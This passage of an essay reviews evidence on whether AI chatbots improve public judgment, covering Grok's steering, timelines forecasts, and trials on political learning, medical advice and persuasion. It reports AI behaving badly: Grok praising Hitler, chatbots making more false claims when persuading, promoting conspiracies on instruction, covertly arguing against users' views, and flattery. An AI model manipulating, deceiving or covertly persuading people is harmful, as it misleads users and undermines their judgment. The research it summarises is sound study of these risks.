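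Owners and governments may also try to steer the answers. In 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company reversed many of the changes. The Argument reports that a later version still scored as left-leaning in one analysis, and concludes that a model's training text makes its politics hard to change. From Arse to Elbow reaches the opposite conclusion using newer data, in which Grok nudged people towards the centre-right and its rivals nudged them towards the centre-left. Patient steering may therefore be possible even if crude attempts tend to fail.

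States have more power to insist. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers of Chinese models such as DeepSeek train them to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Such blind spots could also hurt the rulers. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. Democracies face the same temptation. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings*, recalls Farrell's work with Abe Newman on how governments use centralised systems, such as the SWIFT banking network, to coerce. A few chatbots that most people consult would be another such system. González-Bailón (2026), in *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, argues that no design can guarantee that an information system will serve collective goals, and that the public has to assert authority over the system's priorities.

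### Where answers are cheap to check

Even if nobody steers it, AI may improve reasoning more in some fields than in others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argued in reply to Forethought in 2026 that AI speeds up fields with quick, easy feedback, such as mathematics and programming, and does little for philosophy, long-term strategy or even economics. This is because AI is trained by marking huge numbers of attempts, which a computer can do overnight for a programming exercise but nobody can do for plans covering the next thirty years. Dai could, for example, have an AI system think at length about an unfamiliar research paper, but still couldn't get a trustworthy verdict on whether the paper's conclusions were reasonable, and saw little sign of improvement.

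Dai adds that manipulation also has quick feedback, because it is soon clear whether a person liked or believed an answer. Training could then make AI more persuasive without making it more accurate. This would repeat the pattern of the older technologies, which helped most with practical decisions and least with public questions that nobody could settle quickly.

Dai's evidence is one user's experience, and models are changing fast. Skills learned on checkable problems might carry over to others, and developers are trying several ways to make models better at noticing their own mistakes. The argument also doesn't cover every public question, since forecasts of elections or inflation can eventually be scored.

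Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* reaches a related conclusion about what limits tools for better reasoning. Two years earlier, the limit was mainly the quality of the models. Now it is increasingly development effort, since Forethought is confident that developers could already build several very useful tools but haven't. As AI takes over more of the research and programming, development effort will become abundant for anyone with enough computing power. The limits will then be shortages of computing power, people's trust, and ways to tell whether a tool's answers are good.

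The last two vary with the kind of tool. An AI forecaster can earn trust through its published record. A tool that rules on misinformation is riskier, because a mediocre one that becomes popular early may keep recommending itself and disparaging better rivals. Forethought worries most about tools for conceptual questions, since people easily mistake a satisfying explanation for a correct one. A company that trains its system on users' ratings might make it more persuasive instead of more truthful, and have no way of noticing.

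If this is right, there is still a case for deliberate work, but for a different kind. Programming a tool by hand may soon be wasted effort, as those who favour waiting have argued. It is safer to collect examples of good decisions, to record how researchers argue with one another, and to train models only on data from before a certain date, which lets people test forecasting methods on later events. The first two in particular happen at human speed, so cheaper AI labour later may not make up for a late start.

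### What four cases can prove

Someone who accepts the resemblance might want to turn the record into a probability. A standard way to do so is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case will be a success is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before any evidence, that the cases are independent once the rate is fixed, and that the next case is of the same kind as the others. Here a success would be a large improvement in society's judgment that no one was aiming at.

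| How someone scores the record | Successes | Cases | Probability for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large default gain from any of the four technologies | 0 | 4 | 1/6 |
| The same, but all four count as one linked case | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two of the four count as successes | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Any default gain at all counts as success | 4 | 4 | 5/6 |

The last row has some support. Searching online helped people name the cause of an illness, and people who stayed on Facebook did slightly better on a news quiz than people who left. But if we use that row, the rule gives only the chance that AI will bring *some* default gain, and hardly anybody doubts that it will.

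The choice of formula matters much less than how we score the technologies. Some statisticians prefer to add ½ to the successes and 1 to the cases, which gives 10 per cent for the first row instead of the 17 per cent that Laplace's rule gives. Scoring two technologies differently raises the answer from 17 per cent to 50. People who disagree about AI should therefore debate what counts as a large gain, and preferably settle that before looking at the cases.

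Search engines and social media are not fully independent cases, because both run on the web and earn most of their money from advertising. If advertising explains why neither improved judgment much, they amount to one piece of evidence about advertising, which may not apply to a chatbot that people pay for by subscription.

The choice of cases and the date of scoring are also open to dispute. Adding print as a success would change the first row to one success in five, which gives 2/7. Print helped spread the Enlightenment, but only three centuries after Gutenberg. Someone scoring it after one century would have found Europe fighting over religion. Social media has existed for little more than twenty years, so its score could also change.

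Finally, the rule says nothing about whether AI belongs in the class. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a person thinks it equally likely that AI does or doesn't resemble the earlier technologies. If it does, they put the chance of a large default gain at 1/6. If it doesn't, they put it at 60 per cent. Their overall estimate is

0.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 38 per cent.

Most of that comes from the 60 per cent, on which the record provides no evidence. Four cases are enough to make confidence in large default gains look unwarranted, but far too few to rule out such gains.

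### Counting from ChatGPT

Even a large gain could come too late to help with decisions about AI. The efforts that improved judgment with earlier technologies came years after the technologies themselves. The table adds those delays to late 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

| Earlier effort | Delay | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer weather forecasts | About 5 years | 2027 |
| Wikipedia | 10 years | 2032 |
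| Community Notes | 15 years | 2037 |
| IARPA's forecasting tournament | 20 years | 2042 |
| Research on lateral reading | 28 years | 2050 |

Gains that nobody aimed at have varied even more in how long they took. Sardine prices in Kerala converged within weeks of mobile phones arriving, while factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects some of the most important developments before almost all of these dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks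 before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI.

The group's expectations have changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even under the group's most aggressive model, there was then less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's estimate three months later. Forecasts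 that change this quickly could change back, though all three revisions in 2026 brought the dates closer.

Others expect slower change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the new estimates, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030, and has a section on the many sceptics. The best-known slower view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* discusses alongside the AI 2027 scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology, regardless of what it can do in a laboratory.

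If the slower view is right, most of the delays in the table would leave societies enough time to learn from their mistakes, as they did with print. If the AI Futures Project is right, only a response as quick as the meteorologists' would be fast enough, and the meteorologists had a long head start. AI could shorten the delays by doing the programming and research, but people would still have to come to trust the tools and learn when not to.

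Acting on a forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon has risks of its own. Farrell and Shalizi describe asking someone close to Musk's programme of American government cuts whether dismissing large numbers of expert staff would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. If the timing turned out to be wrong, collecting test questions for AI forecasters would do far less harm than dismissing experts.

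## What do experiments with AI show so far?

Researchers can test AI directly as well as compare it with older technologies. Most of their experiments use general chatbots, which companies sell for help with everything from recipes to computer code and tax questions. Any improvement in users' beliefs is therefore close to a gain that nobody aimed at, although developers do train their models for accuracy.

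These results go out of date quickly. The main trials of political learning and medical advice used models from 2024, while the latest experiments on persuasion took place in 2026.

### About as good as a search engine

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults in the days after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users said they had asked one about politics or current affairs before the vote, which comes to 13 per cent of eligible voters. That is probably an upper limit, because when people listed their sources of political information for the previous four weeks, only 9 per cent named chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television and 29 per cent for internet search.

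The researchers then ran trials with 2,858 other people. In the main one, 1,147 participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, on a seven-point scale. They researched two of the four topics and then rated all the statements again. About half, chosen at random, used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and the rest used a search engine. With either tool, the gap between belief in true and false statements widened by about a quarter of a point more on the topics people had researched than on those they had not. Search did better here than in the experiments with recent false news stories, perhaps because these issues are older.

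The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 points, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.09 points in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. The chatbots could have taught people anywhere from a third less than search did to half more. In the remaining trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for one side. People's beliefs became as accurate as they did with ordinary GPT-4o. Flattery may do less harm when people are looking up facts than when they want approval.

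In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help and felt confident about what they had learned, but Google produced similar results for both learning and confidence. ChatGPT did help people understand the material they had looked up better.

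If a chatbot is only as good as a search engine, switching to it adds little to what voters know unless they look up more. In the British trial, the research took 17.9 minutes with a chatbot and 19.8 with a search engine, so someone who spent as long on politics as before could cover about 10 per cent more topics. But people in the older experiments with decision aids tended to save effort instead.

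How much people learn from a chatbot may also depend on how hard they think. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations between 152 people and Llama 3.1, which was told to act as a tutor. Longer explanations were associated with greater knowledge only when people's messages showed signs of mental effort, such as discussing causes or expressing doubt. Confidence rose with the amount of explanation even without signs of insight. The study had no comparison group and inferred effort from people's choice of words, so the evidence is only suggestive.

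### What patients leave out

Medical advice is a harder test, because the patient has to supply much of the information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of illnesses, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant a search engine or their own knowledge. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

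The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it got the whole description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |

People without a chatbot had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as people with one, which implies a success rate of up to about 48 per cent for those without. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing what to do. Overall, 43 per cent of those choices were right, compared with 56 per cent for the models alone and 20 per cent for random guessing.

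Some of the loss came from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small changes in wording also affected the models' advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

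The rest of the loss came from how people used the models' replies. The replies included about two suggested conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39 per cent were relevant, so people chose little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Doctors have had similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one.

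Newer models know more medicine, but the models in this trial already named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, so extra knowledge could recover little of that loss. A model that questioned patients as a doctor does, and then gave one clear recommendation, might recover much more. Companies have a commercial reason to build one, since people return to a service that helps them. But the usual tests may not reveal the problem. In this trial, the models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with them, and tests on simulated patients, played by another language model, were not much better.

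### Higher scores and inflated confidence

Fernandes and colleagues ran two experiments in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test. The experiments had 246 and 452 participants, according to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the norm, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points on average. Users of what-if analysis in the 1990s overrated their tool in a similar way, although AI did at least improve people's answers.

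AI may not be responsible for all of this overconfidence, since people often overrate themselves without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, including a group that had no AI. Participants predicted their scores on a final test, and on average every group guessed too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions out of six, and people who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The AI users rated themselves slightly higher relative to their results, as the earlier experiments would suggest, but chance could easily explain the difference. AI also had no detectable effect on how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

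People may also misjudge when AI is worth using. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected to use AI for 20 per cent of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but that the actual rate was 38 per cent. The study found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort.

The results for forecasting are more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant they could consult freely. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to give advice in the style of a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). Both versions made people 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a comparison group. When the researchers left out one question with unusual results, the gain was 41 per cent with the superforecaster version and 29 per cent with the overconfident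 one.

Surprisingly, even deliberately poor advice improved forecasts, so much of the gain from a general model may come without anyone aiming for it. But the comparison group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much either assistant would help someone who otherwise had no AI. If people mainly copied the assistant's numbers, a group's average forecast may also have improved less than its members' individual forecasts did, as with the voters who copied a website.

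### More claims and more errors

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots were instructed to change people's minds. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The average conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a follow-up of people who had talked to GPT-4o, around two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

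Supplying more information was the most persuasive approach. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use more evidence. The table shows what percentage of their claims were accurate.

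| Model | Instructions to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 claims that somebody could check, and 16 per cent of them were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1 claims, and 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The number of false claims therefore rose from

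5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 to 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6.

The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.5. Listeners therefore heard both true and false claims, much as Facebook users got both from one feed, but the model had selected even the true ones to support one side.

False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to make a model more truthful without making it less persuasive.

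Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage in such conversations. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Across several leading models, belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative.

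Two results were more encouraging. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards are inexpensive, and a company may adopt them mainly to avoid a scandal. But someone must choose to add them, so this experiment is little evidence that conversation with AI favours the truth by default.

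Newer models are also more persuasive than human experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it only when it had to write at human speed and length. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

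### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In those experiments, researchers chose the topic and made sure the conversation took place, but people rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them outside a study. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. They told it to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

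Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open argument with a chatbot moved a comparison group's opinions by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the first effect is about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the second is 21 points.

Rarity explains part of the difference. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. The instruction raised the proportion of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

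0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open argument. A passing remark probably persuades people much less than a sustained argument, and the median conversation that mentioned basic income had only 54 words about it. People also became somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers kept the instruction mild and did not train the models to persuade. It may also overstate this, because they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Other writers had also noticed the contrast between laboratory results and ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, wrote that it may be hard to turn AI's ability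 to persuade into real influence, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

The result is reassuring about manipulation, but it also suggests a limit to the good an accurate chatbot can do. If people discuss public affairs with a chatbot too rarely for hidden arguments to change their minds, the chatbot will also have few chances to correct their mistakes. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, as the midterm elections approached. Only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on elections and voting, and about 6 per cent touched on politics, public policy and social issues in the broadest sense.

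### A fifth of the way to the chatbot

In the March 2026 *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the theory that chatbots bring opinions closer together. Burn-Murdoch reports that all the leading chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions and towards those of experts, whether the chatbots leaned to the centre-right like Grok or to the centre-left like its rivals. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than among the public.

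The chatbots talked with simulated users, not people. Hvylya explains that each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey, and that half of the users came with no background information. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that these users were themselves language models, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated their final opinions by weighting their original position at 80 per cent and the chatbot's answer at 20 per cent.

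The second objection is serious. Suppose one user is at +10 on a political scale and another is at −10, and a chatbot gives both of them an answer at +2. By this method, their new positions are

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 2 = −7.6.

The gap between the two users shrinks from 20 to 16. It would shrink by a fifth whatever position the chatbot took, as long as it gave both users the same answer. The method therefore assumes that people move towards the chatbot. Rosen-Birch adds that Burn-Murdoch justified the weights with a study of models instructed to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually are not.

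The test still provides some information about the chatbots, because the gap would have stayed at 20 if they had simply repeated each user's opinion. Burn-Murdoch reports that they moderated extreme views even when they knew the user's politics. Rosen-Birch's complaint that the article ignores flattery is therefore not quite fair, although a simulated user may not draw out flattery the way a real person does over months. Simulated patients also did better than real ones in Bean and colleagues' trial.

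Experiments with real people offer partial support. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, with no evidence that AI could increase it. But the AI in that study had instructions to influence people. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who researched a topic with an ordinary chatbot moved slightly towards progressive views, as did people who used a search engine. Neither tool had a distinct effect on extreme views.

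Moderate answers are not necessarily neutral or correct, either. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote. The researchers consider them unsuitable for election advice.

### One person at a time

All of these experiments measured individuals, and none of the treatments lasted longer than eight weeks. None compared the decisions of government departments or companies that were given AI with those of others that weren't. Organisations may benefit slowly, as factories did from electric motors. But they might avoid some of the problems that patients had, since a company can send a model its complete records instead of relying on an employee's summary.

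Like the experiments on social media, these did not measure how widespread use of the technology could change the rest of society. If millions of people stop visiting news sites because chatbots answer their questions, some of those sites may close, and chatbots will then have less reliable reporting to use. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about attempts to influence the sources that chatbots use for political answers. If such attempts succeed, chatbots and search engines could become less accurate together, and a trial comparing them would still find them about equally good.
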